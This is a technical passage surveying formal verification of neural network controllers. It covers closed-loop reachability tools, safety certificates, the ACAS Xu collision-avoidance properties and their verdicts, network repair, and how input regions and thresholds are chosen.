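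CLIPPER, the verifier presented in *Closing the Loop*, applies linear bounds with branch and bound to the closed loop. It links all the steps into one graph in which each step contains a copy of the controller and a description of the motion. It bounds the network in the usual way and adds linear bounds for terms in the equations of motion, such as speed multiplied by the cosine of the heading. If the bounds are inconclusive, it can split on a hidden unit, the start region, or the state at a later step. In two tests with the same number of pieces, allowing splits at later steps made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting the start region alone.

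Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 problems from a 2025 competition for closed-loop verification and counted 10 as solved, against 8 for CORA, the next best tool. However, four of the 12 specifications are false, and a tool received credit on those just for computing a reachable set. Of the eight that hold, CLIPPER proved six and CORA five. On the car problem, CLIPPER took 79 seconds, CORA took 13, and OvertPoly, the forward method that served as FABRIC's baseline, took 3,941. None of the tools could verify a quadrotor with 12 state variables or a docking spacecraft with four.

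### Certificates for runs of any length

Forward analysis covers a fixed number of steps, often only seconds of operation. Teuber and colleagues object that a car's cruise control must be safe however long the trip is. A certificate avoids this limit. It is a function V that assigns a number to every state and satisfies conditions on a single step that guarantee safety over a run of any length.

There are two classic kinds. A barrier function has high values in unsafe states, and a proof shows that no run can cross from low values to high ones. A Lyapunov function falls as the system approaches its target. Mandal and colleagues combine them in a reach-while-avoid certificate, which has three conditions:

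- V is at most β in every start state.
- V is at least α in every unsafe state, where α is greater than β.
- From any state outside the goal with V at most β, one step lowers V by at least a fixed amount ε.

If V also has a lower bound, it can't keep falling forever, so every run reaches the goal. No run passes through an unsafe state, because V would first have to rise.

For the two-action controller with s = 0.2, let V equal d while the vehicle is approaching at a distance of at least 0.2. Let V be 2 in the unsafe states and 0 once the vehicle has turned away. The conditions hold with β = 1, α = 2 and ε = 0.2. A go action lowers V by 0.2, and a turn lowers it from at least 0.2 to 0. Since V starts at 1 or less, every run ends within five steps. With s = 0.3, the third condition fails at d = 0.45, where one step raises V from 0.45 to 2.

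Finding V for a realistic system is the hard part. Mandal and colleagues train a second network to serve as V and fix its values by hand in the goal and unsafe states, as in the example, so that the second condition holds automatically. For large state spaces, they train a series of certificates, each covering part of the task. A verifier then checks the remaining conditions. It needs to consider only one step of the motion, but even that can be difficult, and most tools in the 2026 competition had difficulty with the drone's Lyapunov function.

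### From a physical proof back to an output constraint

VerSAILLE, Teuber and colleagues' method, also uses single-step conditions, but it takes them from an existing proof about the physical system. Control engineers have often proved which actions are safe in a given state without specifying which one the controller should choose. The set of safe actions is called a control envelope. For a car following another, the envelope always includes full braking, and includes other accelerations only if the gap and relative speed make them safe.

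The method has three stages:

1. An engineer proves that any controller that stays within the envelope is safe forever. The proof is written in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for programs that interact with differential equations. It relies on an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and remains true after every permitted action.
2. A tool called ModelPlex turns the envelope into a formula that states whether an action is permitted in a given state.
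3. A network verifier searches for a state that satisfies the invariant and in which the network chooses a forbidden action. If there is none, the safety proof carries over to the network.

The third stage is an ordinary search for a counterexample. The invariant is the input region, and the forbidden actions form the unsafe output region, which can change with the input.

In the two-action example, turning is always permitted, and going forward is permitted only if it leaves d at 0.2 or more. The invariant is that d is at least 0.2. The verifier therefore looks for a distance from 0.2 up to, but not including, 0.2 + s at which the controller goes forward. With s = 0.2, the region ends just below 0.4 and the answer is unsat, so every run is safe. With s = 0.3, the region ends just below 0.5 and the answer is sat; d = 0.45 is one counterexample. Property B has the same form, but in this example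 the physics determines the input region.

A pass guarantees safety, but the verifier can also fail a controller that is safe. Suppose s = 0.3 and every run starts between 0.5 and 0.7, not including 0.7. One step takes the vehicle to between 0.2 and 0.4, where it turns in time. Every run is safe, but the verifier returns 0.45 as a counterexample, even though the vehicle is never at that distance.

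Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) had already met a similar problem in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, which examined VerticalCAS, a simplified system that avoids collisions by climbing or descending. They called an advisory "safeable" if a later advisory could still prevent a collision, and searched for states in which a network issued an unsafeable advisory although a safeable one existed. The solver found counterexamples in 3,957 of 42,032 queries. Some arose because the unsafe regions for "climb" and "descend" met at a single point, so the network had to switch between the two at exactly that point. Julian and colleagues considered this requirement too strict for any neural network and proposed leaving out states in which only one advisory was safeable.

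Julian and colleagues had to replace the curved boundaries of their regions with straight lines because their solver accepted only linear constraints. VerSAILLE uses a procedure called Mosaic, which also starts from linear approximations but then checks each suspected counterexample against the exact formula. For one VerticalCAS network, the approximation alone produced false counterexamples, and the exact check was needed to complete the proof.

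Teuber and colleagues tested eight VerticalCAS networks, one for each possible previous advisory except "clear of conflict", against an intruder in level flight. Only the two used after "do not climb" and "do not descend" were safe. In one counterexample, a network advised the aircraft to climb and then reversed the advisory, which led to a collision six seconds later. The verdicts do not cover any "clear of conflict" advisories that the networks issue, and these accounted for 2,605 of the 3,957 counterexamples that Julian and colleagues found. When Teuber and colleagues allowed the intruder to climb or descend, even the two safe networks had counterexamples.

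### Guards built from the failing regions

Whether a runtime guard is useful depends on how the system moves. In the example with s = 0.3, a guard that forces a turn whenever d is from 0.4 up to 0.5 makes every run safe without changing the network. With s = 0.2, the same guard is unnecessary because the controller's choices there never lead to a collision.

Clavière and colleagues suggest a monitor that hands control to a more robust controller when an encounter begins in a state without a safety proof. The monitor would also switch controllers in some harmless encounters, because these states have not been proved unsafe either. Mosaic can list all the regions in which a network leaves its envelope. It found between 5,259 and 49,428 such regions for each of the six unsafe VerticalCAS networks, taking about four to five and a half hours per network. Teuber and colleagues propose using such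 regions to design fallback controllers or to retrain the network. A monitor can also work without precomputed regions by checking each chosen action against the ModelPlex formula, but it then needs a safe alternative ready whenever it rejects an action.

### The case for one-step checks

One-step checks don't need a model of the surroundings, which is a considerable advantage when no reliable model exists. A small modelling error can invalidate a closed-loop proof. If the true step in the example were 0.21 instead of 0.2, a run from 0.4 would reach 0.19 and turn too late, but the verdict on property B would be the same.

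The ACAS Xu proofs assume an intruder that never changes course and an ownship that follows every advisory immediately. Bak and Tran acknowledge that a faster intruder could deliberately force a collision, so no controller could pass against every possible intruder. These assumptions weaken a proof of safety much more than a finding that a collision can occur, because a system that fails under ideal conditions can hardly be called safe under worse ones.

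One-step checks also scale to larger networks. According to *Closing the Loop*, open-loop verifiers can handle large networks, but the most precise closed-loop tools can't. The largest networks that Teuber and colleagues verified had 270 ReLU units. Some open-loop verifiers handle hundreds of thousands, but Teuber and colleagues point out that those checks cover only tiny parts of the input space, whereas VerSAILLE covers the full input range.

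Faster one-step verifiers also benefit the closed-loop methods that rely on them. VerSAILLE and certificates both reduce safety over time to single-step properties that a network verifier checks. They also justify the choice of input region. An engineer who writes property B without a model still has to decide whether "near" ends at 0.4 or 0.5, and the right answer depends on how far the vehicle moves in one step.

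## Why one controller passes one property and fails another

The two-action controller turns at every distance from 0 to 0.35 but not at every distance from 0 to 0.5, so it passes property B on the smaller region and fails it on the larger one, where it still passes property A. These verdicts are consistent because each concerns only one property's inputs and outputs. One verdict determines another only when the regions of the two properties are nested.

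### When one verdict implies another

A controller passes the property (X₁, Y₁) if no input in X₁ gives an output in Y₁. A controller that passes this property also passes any property (X₂, Y₂) for which X₂ lies inside X₁ and Y₂ lies inside Y₁. Any input that violated the second property would also violate the first, because the input would lie in X₁ and its output in Y₁. For the same reason, a controller that fails (X₂, Y₂) also fails (X₁, Y₁). *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Yang, Zheng and Chen, 2024) states the rule in terms of safe outputs: a property becomes weaker when its input set shrinks and its set of allowed outputs grows.

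Without nesting, passing the first property does not guarantee passing the second. If X₂ contains an input outside X₁, a controller can be safe throughout X₁ and unsafe at that input. If Y₂ contains an output outside Y₁, a controller that always gives that output passes the first property and fails the second.

Properties A and B have the same input region, so only their outputs matter. A forbids a go score above 0.6, and B forbids a go score at least as high as the turn score. Scores of 0.5 for go and 0.4 for turn are unsafe only under B, while scores of 0.7 and 0.9 are unsafe only under A. Neither unsafe region contains the other, and adding constants to the controller's two scores produces all four combinations of verdicts:

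| Added to go | Added to turn | Highest go score | Smallest turn − go | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.1 | Holds | Violated |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | Holds | Holds |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | −0.1 | Violated | Violated |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 | Violated | Holds |

The third controller chooses the same action as the first at every distance but gets a different verdict on A, because A limits the size of a score, while B compares two scores.

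If a network keeps the same best action everywhere within some distance of an input, it also does so within any smaller distance, so a verifier can skip the smaller checks. Katz and colleagues tested one ACAS Xu network for this property around five chosen inputs, at five distances from 0.01 to 0.1. Around three of the inputs, the network passed at 0.1, which settled the four smaller distances. Around the other two, it passed at 0.025 and below but failed at 0.05 and above, so the limit for each lies between 0.025 and 0.05.

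A tool can narrow down such a limit by repeated halving. Yang and colleagues built this into their verifier, Reinfier, which searches for the strictest version of a property that a controller satisfies. For the two-action controller, an engineer could lower the limit in property A from 0.6 to 0.5 before the controller failed, and extend the region of property B to any distance less than 0.4.

### The ACAS Xu networks and their ten properties

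Each ACAS Xu network takes five inputs: the intruder's distance, bearing and relative heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The system chooses which of its 45 networks to run based on the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which has nine values from 0 to 100 seconds. For example, N4,5 is the network for a previous advisory of "strong left" and 20 seconds to loss of vertical separation.

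Each network has six hidden layers of 50 units. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one by 3 degrees per second. The developers first tried a single network, then split it into 45 to make lookups faster.

The table lists the ten properties that Katz and colleagues checked. Distances are in feet, speeds in feet per second and angles in radians, and positive bearings are to the left. "COC" stands for clear of conflict. The controller chooses the action with the lowest score.

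| No. | Input limits | Requirement | Networks tested | 2017 verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distance at least 55,947.691; own speed at least 1,145; intruder speed at most 60 | COC scores at most 1,500 | All 45 | Holds on 41, undecided on 4 |
| 2 | Same as property 1 | COC never has the highest score | The 36 with a previous advisory other than COC | Holds on 1, violated on 35 |
| 3 | Distance 1,500 to 1,800; bearing −0.06 to 0.06; heading at least 3.10; own speed at least 980; intruder speed at least 960 | COC never has the lowest score | All except N1,7, N1,8 and N1,9 | Holds on all 42 |
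| 4 | Distance 1,500 to 1,800; bearing −0.06 to 0.06; heading 0; own speed at least 1,000; intruder speed 700 to 800 | COC never has the lowest score | All except N1,7, N1,8 and N1,9 | Holds on all 42 |
| 5 | Distance 250 to 400; bearing 0.2 to 0.4; heading −π to −π + 0.005; own speed 100 to 400; intruder speed 0 to 400 | Strong right has the lowest score | N1,1 | Holds |
| 6 | Distance 12,000 to 62,000; bearing 0.7 to π or −π to −0.7; heading −π to −π + 0.005; own speed 100 to 1,200; intruder speed 0 to 1,200 | COC has the lowest score | N1,1 | Holds |
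| 7 | Distance 0 to 60,760; any angles; own speed 100 to 1,200; intruder speed 0 to 1,200 | Neither strong turn ever has the lowest score | N1,9 | Undecided |
| 8 | Distance 0 to 60,760; bearing −π to −0.75π; heading −0.1 to 0.1; both speeds 600 to 1,200 | Weak left or COC has the lowest score | N2,9 | Violated |
| 9 | Distance 2,000 to 7,000; bearing −0.4 to −0.14; heading −π to −π + 0.01; own speed 100 to 150; intruder speed 0 to 150 | Strong left has the lowest score | N3,3 | Holds |
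| 10 | Distance 36,000 to 60,760; bearing 0.7 to π; heading −π to −π + 0.01; own speed 900 to 1,200; intruder speed 600 to 1,200 | COC has the lowest score | N4,5 | Holds |

Among properties tested on the same network, the only pairs that share any inputs are property 1 with each of properties 2, 6 and 7. Neither set of inputs contains the other in any of these pairs, so no verdict in the table implies another.

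N4,5 passes property 10, which requires clear of conflict to be the best action, but fails property 2, which requires only that it not be the worst. *SpecRepair* (Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues, 2021) includes this failure in a list of violations compiled for work on repairing networks. Passing the stricter requirement doesn't guarantee passing the weaker one here because the two properties cover different inputs. Property 10 covers intruders flying at 600 feet per second or more, and property 2 covers those flying at 60 or less.

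### Properties 1 and 2

Differences in inputs cannot explain the verdicts on properties 1 and 2, which have exactly the same input limits. In both, the intruder is very far away and almost stationary, and the ownship flies close to its top speed. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues express each requirement as a margin that is negative when the output is unsafe. If c is the clear-of-conflict score, the two margins are

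- property 1: 1,500 − c
- property 2: (highest of the other four scores) − c.

Suppose that c is 20 and every other score is 10 or less. The first margin is 1,480, so the input easily satisfies property 1. But clear of conflict ranks as the worst action, so the second margin is at most −10 and the input violates property 2. If c were 1,600 and another score were 1,700, the input would violate property 1 and satisfy property 2.

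Property 1 stayed undecided on at most four of the 35 networks that violate property 2, so at least 31 networks provably pass property 1 and fail property 2. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) counts 34 violations of property 2 rather than 35, which would lower that minimum to 30.

Katz and colleagues attribute the property 2 violations, which they later judged acceptable, to the networks' strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory. They tested property 2 only on the networks used when the previous advisory was a turn, so the bias there is against clear of conflict. Clear of conflict can therefore rank last even when its score is far from 1,500.

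### What the reward leaves out

Training adjusts a network's weights to improve a single number, such as an average error or a total reward. If a property isn't part of this number, training can improve it only as a side effect. Yang and colleagues compared four controllers that balance a pole on a cart. All four earned the maximum reward of 500 in all 100 test runs. The property required a push to the right whenever the cart was near the left edge and moving right while the pole leaned far to the right. Only one controller satisfied it. Yang and colleagues had penalised violations while training that controller, and had repeated the process until a verifier proved the property. The results were similar on a task with a cart on a spring, where all the controllers earned −50 and only the one trained this way passed.

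*Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2021) reports a broader comparison of seven trained agents on 43 properties for about 30 video games. These properties concern whole games rather than single outputs, so the researchers played each game from 30 different starts and checked every step. Of the 301 pairs of agent and property, 72 passed. All seven agents failed the same 24 properties and passed the same four, but their results differed on the other 15.

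Agents with higher rewards also tended to have more safe runs, with a correlation of 0.69. But the properties agents satisfied weren't always the ones people would find easy. In the game *Assault*, the player loses a life if their gun overheats from firing too often. Holding fire for a moment prevents this, but every agent let the gun overheat. In other games, some agents never lost a life, which is much harder for a human player.

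Giacobbe and colleagues then added a guard to two of the agents that blocked actions that would lead to a violation within five steps. The guarded agents satisfied all the properties that need only short foresight. Their rewards rose only marginally on average, so training for reward had provided little incentive to avoid these violations.

A reward can even favour violations. Corsi and colleagues tracked a simulated robot's safe rate while it learned to reach targets without a map. The rate was high at first, when the robot hardly moved. Late in training, the rate dropped because the robot had begun to take shorter paths closer to obstacles, though it still reached its targets.

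### Random seeds and thin data

Two training runs with the same reward can also produce controllers with different verdicts. Marchesini and colleagues trained their water-monitoring boat with several random seeds, which determined the network's initial weights and the sequence of targets. The best controllers all reached their targets about 95% of the time. The table gives their average violation rates, in per cent of the input region, on three properties:

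| Controller type | Requirement | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | Obstacle on the left: go straight or turn right | 9.3 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Scores | Obstacle on the right: go straight or turn left | 3.0 | 4.1 | 0.0 |
| Scores | Obstacles on both sides: go straight | 7.1 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Continuous | Obstacle on the left: go straight or turn right | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Continuous | Obstacle on the right: go straight or turn left | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
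| Continuous | Obstacles on both sides: go straight | 3.6 | 6.3 | 3.1 |

The scoring controllers from seed 3 had no measured violations of the first two properties, but they violated the third on 3.4% of its region. The first two properties are mirror images of each other, but training on a symmetric task doesn't guarantee a symmetric network, so a controller can violate one more often than the other. With seed 1, the violation rate on one was three times the rate on the other.

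Amir, Corsi and colleagues checked a much larger group of controllers with the complete verifier Marabou in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (2022). They trained 780 controllers for a small wheeled robot, 260 with each of three standard algorithms, and kept only those that had succeeded in at least 96% of their training runs. The reward function gave credit for progress towards the target, added 1 for arriving and subtracted 1 for a collision.

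Three of their properties forbid driving forward into an obstacle that is straight ahead, slightly to the left or slightly to the right when the robot could turn instead. The other three forbid endless turning on the spot, either alternately left and right or in full circles in one direction. The table shows how many of each algorithm's 260 controllers violated each property:

| Forbidden behaviour | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
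|---|---|---|---|
| Collision, obstacle to the left | 259 | 255 | 196 |
| Collision, obstacle ahead | 248 | 254 | 197 |
| Collision, obstacle to the right | 258 | 252 | 207 |
| Alternating turns | 260 | 145 | 214 |
| Full circles to the left | 56 | 5 | 26 |
| Full circles to the right | 56 | 120 | 30 |

The counts for full circles are minimums, because about 450 of those checks timed out. Even so, no algorithm was best on every property. PPO had the fewest collisions, but Reinforce had far fewer alternating loops. Nearly all the Reinforce controllers that turned in circles did so to the right.

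Between 53 and 64 of the PPO controllers passed each of the three collision properties, but only 24 passed all three. If the verdicts had been statistically independent, the expected number would have been about three, so a controller that passed one property was clearly more likely to pass the others. Still, at least 29 controllers passed one property and failed another.

The collision and loop properties can also conflict. A robot that always turned right would never drive into anything, so it would pass all three collision properties, but it would circle forever. Of the 28 controllers from all three algorithms that passed the collision properties, only two also passed the loop properties. Both were trained with PPO, and one needed to be twice as far from obstacles as the other before it would move forward.

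A controller may also pass one property and fail another because its training data include few examples from some regions. If an engineer drew ACAS Xu inputs evenly from their full ranges, about one in 5,000 would fall in the region of properties 1 and 2. Only one in 40 million would fall in the region of property 3, which covers head-on encounters, so mistakes there would barely affect the average error. Developers can collect extra data for dangerous situations, and a small region doesn't make failure inevitable, since all 42 networks tested on property 3 passed it.

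### Whether repairing one property breaks another

An engineer can remove a violation by changing the network's weights, but the same weights also determine the network's outputs for other inputs. Suppose the two-action controller must also satisfy a property C, which requires it to go forward at every distance from 0.6 to 1, and it already does. To make the controller satisfy property B, the engineer adds a constant to the turn score. Adding 0.15 is enough, and C still holds. Adding 0.3 also fixes the violation of B, but it makes the controller turn at distances from 0.6 up to 0.7, which violates C.

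Some properties cannot all be satisfied at once. If C began at a distance of 0.5 instead of 0.6, properties B and C would require opposite actions at 0.5, and no weights could satisfy both.

Bauer-Marquart and colleagues tested four repair tools on 36 ACAS Xu repair tasks, with a limit of three hours per task. Their own tool, SpecRepair, searches for counterexamples and resumes training with a penalty for each one it finds, doubling the penalty for any that survive. A verifier checks the final network. SpecRepair succeeded 28 times. nRepair, the method from *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly* (2020), changes the few units that contribute most to the violation, and it succeeded 29 times. Of the other two tools, one succeeded three times and the other never did.

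All of these successes were repairs of property 2. N2,9 violates both property 2 and property 8, and SpecRepair and nRepair each repaired property 2 on it. None of the tools could repair properties 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8 together, but this doesn't prove that the five conflict, because none could repair property 8 alone either. Later tools did better. *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, a 2024 comparison, reports four methods that removed all the ACAS Xu violations in its tests.

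To measure side effects, Bauer-Marquart and colleagues compared the repaired networks with the originals on inputs drawn evenly from the input ranges. The median SpecRepair network chose the same action as the original for 99.5% of inputs, and the median nRepair network for 87.6%. One of SpecRepair's successful repairs, N2,7, is listed as agreeing with the original on only 14.5% of inputs.

Even 99.5% agreement doesn't show that a repair preserved the other properties. At that rate, the action can differ on one input in 200, and the region of property 3 is only one 40-millionth of the input space. A repair could break property 3 on every input in that region without visibly changing the agreement rate.

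*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) limits side effects by using linear programming to find the smallest change to a single layer that meets the requirement. "Drawdown" is the paper's term for the accuracy a network loses on inputs outside the repair. On a network for handwritten digits, the drawdown was between 1.3 and 5.9 percentage points. Ordinary retraining, where it finished, had a drawdown of between 3.2 and 56 points.

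The same method repaired N2,9 for property 8 with no drawdown, but only on ten two-dimensional slices of the five-dimensional region. The repair changed the last layer. For each of the other layers, the method proved that no suitable change existed.

Further training can make a controller violate a property it once satisfied, even when the training isn't meant to repair anything. Amir and colleagues saved five versions of each controller at different stages of training and checked both full-circle properties on them. They found 21 cases with DDQN in which an earlier version satisfied a property and a later one violated it, ten with Reinforce, and one with PPO, which is designed to limit how much each update changes the controller.

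After a repair, an engineer therefore has to verify every property again. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes how to reuse the earlier search. If the old network had a counterexample, the solver starts in the branch where it found it, then searches the branches it had not reached. In branches that had ended in a contradiction, it checks whether the same contradiction still follows from the new weights. This saves a lot of work after a small change, but much less after a large one.

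### Combining verdicts into one claim

Bauer-Marquart and colleagues define a network as satisfying a list of properties only if it satisfies each of them. If it violates any property, it fails the list. If there are no violations but at least one property is undecided, the list is undecided.

In the 2017 results, 130 of the 171 verdicts (76%) were "holds", but 35 of the 45 networks violated property 2. Another network, N1,9, was undecided on property 7, so at most nine networks passed every property they were tested on. *Repairing Deep Neural Networks Based on Behavior Imitation* (2023) also reports that 35 networks had at least one violation.

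A controller may also pass every property it is tested on because it is tested on very few. Katz and colleagues tested N1,7 and N1,8 only on property 1, so each network had to pass only that one. Adding properties to a list can't increase the number of controllers that pass all of them. In the robot study, 28 of the 780 controllers passed the three collision properties, and two passed all six properties.

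Averages of violation rates aren't this strict. A controller that fails on the entire region of one property and passes nine others has an average rate of only 10%. Adding ten more properties that it passes easily would lower the average to 5%, although the controller would be just as dangerous.

The boat results contain milder examples. The scoring controllers from seed 2 have a lower average rate than those from seed 1 (5.4% against 6.5%) but do worse when there is an obstacle on the right. The continuous controllers from seeds 1 and 3 both average 1.7%, but their rates differ on two of the three properties.

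Weighting each property by the volume of its region would make the problem worse, because property 1's region is about 8,000 times as large as property 3's.

Reporting the highest rate avoids these problems, because a good result on one property can't offset a bad result on another. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues similarly combine properties by taking the smallest margin, which is negative if any requirement fails.

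## Who draws the regions, and what a failure then means

Someone has to choose the input region and the unsafe output region before a verifier can check a property, and that choice can determine the verdict. The two-action controller fails property B, which requires a turn near the obstacle, if "near" means up to a distance of 0.5, but passes if it means up to 0.35. Changing the limit on an output can also change the verdict. The controller passes property A with a limit of 0.6 on the go score, but would fail with a limit of 0.45.

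A violation can therefore mean that the controller is wrong, or that the property demands something it shouldn't.

### One failure accepted and another repaired

Katz and colleagues treated failures of two ACAS Xu safety properties differently. Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never rank worst when the intruder is distant and slow. They accepted its 35 failures because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory. Property 8 requires either "weak left" or "clear of conflict" after a "weak left" advisory, and they planned to retrain the one network that failed it.

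The excuse for property 2 wouldn't have worked for property 8, because property 8 already allows the network to repeat its previous advisory. Simulations had also provided outside evidence against the network by showing the same disagreement with the lookup table.

The stated reason, a preference for repeating weak left, explains only part of the property 2 failure. It explains why weak left gets the best score, which the property permits, but not why clear of conflict scores worse than all four turns, including a strong right turn.

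The 2026 competition results add to the doubt. Besides the 36 networks tested on property 2 in 2017, Ladner and colleagues include the nine whose previous advisory was clear of conflict. A tendency to repeat the previous advisory should help these nine pass. If the results follow the original numbering, as the verdicts suggest, five of them (N1,2 to N1,6) still fail, so something other than repetition must be involved.

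A better defence is that the failures do little harm. The aircraft carries out only the best-scoring action, so it turns whether "clear of conflict" ranks second or fifth. Because the intruder is at least 44 seconds away at the speeds in question, the turn is probably needless rather than dangerous. But needless turns are still a fault, and one stated aim of the ten properties was to rule them out.

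### Revising a property or excusing a controller

Engineers sometimes have good reason to change a property after a failure, because the property itself may be mistaken. The change is easier to trust if they write their excuse for the failure as a new property that the controller could also fail. For property 2, the new property could require that the best-scoring advisory always be either clear of conflict or the previous advisory. Property 8 has this form, so a verifier could check the new requirement on all 36 networks. None of the ten original properties imposes this requirement on property 2's region. The check matters because a solver returns one counterexample per network, and the other failing inputs may not fit the excuse.

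The reason for the change should also come from outside the network. "The networks are biased towards repetition" describes their behaviour without showing that it is desirable. Repetition may well be desirable, since an aircraft that keeps reversing its turns is hard to fly safely, and Bak and Tran found a collision that followed a late switch from weak left to strong right. The lookup table could help settle this. If it also ranks clear of conflict last on the failing inputs, the networks have copied it correctly and any fault lies in the table or the property; otherwise, the networks have copied it badly. Katz and colleagues report this comparison for property 8 but not for property 2.

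### The three networks missing from properties 3 and 4

Properties 3 and 4 forbid the advisory "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and at most 1,800 feet away. Katz and colleagues left out networks N1,7, N1,8 and N1,9 when checking these properties, without giving a reason.

The system uses these three networks when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will not lose vertical separation for 60, 80 or 100 seconds. In property 3, the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they pass within a second. In property 4, the ownship gains at least 200 feet per second on a slower intruder and passes it within nine seconds. In both cases the aircraft pass each other long before they reach similar altitudes, so "clear of conflict" looks like the right advisory.

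The competition includes these networks. The published results don't name the network behind each verdict, but the totals nearly settle what happened to the three:

| Violations on the ACAS Xu benchmark | With the 2017 count for property 2 | With a later count |
|---|---|---|
| Property 2, previous advisory a turn | 35 | 34 |
| Property 2, previous advisory clear of conflict | 5 | 5 |
| Properties 7 and 8 | 2 | 2 |
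| Left for properties 3 and 4 on the three networks | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

The later count comes from the 2023 paper on counterexample-guided repair. So at least five of the six added verdicts are violations, and all six are if that count is right.

The property file leaves out the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation because it isn't among each network's five inputs. Someone who saw only these verdicts might therefore conclude that the networks steer aircraft into head-on collisions. The omission does no harm in a contest between verifiers, where the questions need only have definite answers. But an engineer who "repaired" the three networks to satisfy properties 3 and 4 would train them to make needless turns.

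A pass can mislead in the same way. Twelve other networks cover the same three time values after a previous turn advisory, and all pass both properties. A turn is just as unnecessary there, so these networks may pass only because they tend to repeat the last turn, the same tendency that Katz and colleagues blamed for the failures on property 2.

### Where regions and thresholds come from

Physics gives the clearest justification for a region. Suppose a robot has a top speed of 0.5 metres per second, makes a decision every 0.2 seconds, and needs 0.15 metres to turn away from an obstacle. It can travel 0.1 metres before its next decision, so it must turn whenever the obstacle is less than 0.25 metres away. An engineer who disputes the region can check each figure.

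But a single minimum distance is too strict at lower speeds. At 0.1 metres per second, the same robot needs only 0.17 metres, so driving on at a distance of 0.2 metres would violate the property without being dangerous. The region should depend on speed, but a box with one fixed interval per input can't express that dependence.

Expert rules are harder to check because they rely on words such as "distant" and "significantly slower". In properties 1 and 2, "distant" means at least 55,947.691 feet. The edges of the region are round numbers only in the networks' rescaled input units, where this distance is exactly 0.6 and the two speed limits are 0.45 and −0.45.

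Katz and colleagues also illustrate their properties with a map that colours each intruder position by the advisory the network ranks best. They expected the advisory to be uniform within each coloured area and used the verifier to look for exceptions between the sampled points. A property based on such a map can reveal exceptions to the network's usual behaviour, but it can't show that the usual behaviour is right.

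Regions can also come from training. For example, Marchesini and colleagues draw boxes around a simulated robot's collisions. These boxes concentrate on mistakes the robot has made, but they miss dangers it hasn't encountered, and a person still has to choose their size.

The size of the region also matters in robustness checks, where the region surrounds a chosen input. Katz and colleagues expected the largest distance at which a network passes to differ between inputs, and concluded that engineers would have to set an acceptable distance for each input. That is reasonable if the distances reflect, for example, the error of the sensors. But if engineers set each distance to the largest at which the network passes, the network is guaranteed to pass for every input. Yang and colleagues' search for the strictest property a controller satisfies is useful for measuring the controller, but the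 result can't also be the standard for judging it.

Competition benchmarks have another purpose, to distinguish between verifiers. In ml4acopf, a network predicts how a power grid's generators should meet demand. The property limits how far the prediction may violate the grid's physical constraints, such as the capacity of a transmission line, when demand varies around a known case. The proposers adjusted both the variation in demand and the permitted violation according to whether a simple gradient-based attack could easily find a counterexample. A grid operator would base the permitted violation on what the equipment can withstand.

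Other proposers also chose their instances for difficulty or at random:

| Benchmark | How the proposers chose the instances | Result of α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| ml4acopf | Adjusted the limits against a simple attack | 62 hold, 6 violated, 1 undecided |
| ViT (image classifiers) | Removed instances that an attack could break or basic bounds could prove | 123 hold, 0 violated, 77 undecided |
| TLL Verify Bench (synthetic networks) | Drew the output limit and its direction at random | 20 hold, 12 violated |
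| Challenging Certified Training (image classifiers) | Sampled by how long α,β-CROWN had taken, including timeouts | 27 hold, 11 violated, 22 undecided |

The shares of passes and failures depend heavily on this selection. The ViT benchmark has no known violations largely because its proposers removed the ones they found. Its two networks still misclassify about 40% of ordinary test images. The six violations in ml4acopf show that a verifier can find faults that a simple attack misses, but not that the grid would be in danger.

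### Mining verdict boundaries

The verdict on property B changes when its region reaches 0.4, and an engineer choosing a region would like to know where such changes occur. In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for a different kind of boundary, inside the verifier's search.

When branch and bound splits on ReLU units, the subproblems form a tree. The original problem is the root, and each level fixes one more unit. A positive lower bound on the safety margin proves that a subproblem is safe. The bound usually rises along a path because fewer units remain unstable. The verdict boundary is the set of depths, one for each path, where the bound first becomes positive. An ordinary verifier finds each depth by calculating a bound at every level on the way down.

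Ren and colleagues' tool, BMiner, skips levels by fixing several units at once. One version doubles the depth until it passes the boundary, then repeatedly halves the remaining range. If the boundary is at depth 13, it tries depths 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, then 12, 14 and 13, which takes nine calculations instead of 14. The other version predicts the depth from the bounds found so far. If the bound is −8 at the root and −6 at depth 4, it has risen by 0.5 per level and would reach zero at depth 16, so the tool tries that depth next and corrects its estimate from there. Both versions must still check the opposite setting of every unit fixed on the path so that the proof covers every case.

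The shortcuts rely on the bound rising along each path. With α,β-CROWN, the bound never fell along at least 97% of paths for four of the five networks tested, but for the fifth this was true of only 72% of paths. A fall can waste time but can't produce a false proof, because the tool accepts a subproblem only when its calculated bound is positive.

Ren and colleagues tested BMiner on 500 robustness problems for image classifiers, not controllers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. The predicting version took 17% to 29% less time than α,β-CROWN on average, depending on the network. In the best case it saved 44.7%, and in the worst it took 16.7% longer. It proved 373 properties, compared with 364 for α,β-CROWN. The doubling version saved only about 4% of the time. Most of the gain came from long paths.

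A faster search can turn an undecided verdict into a definite one, but it doesn't show where a region should end. An engineer would still have to run a verifier on regions of different sizes to find the edge at 0.4.

### What the specification format can express

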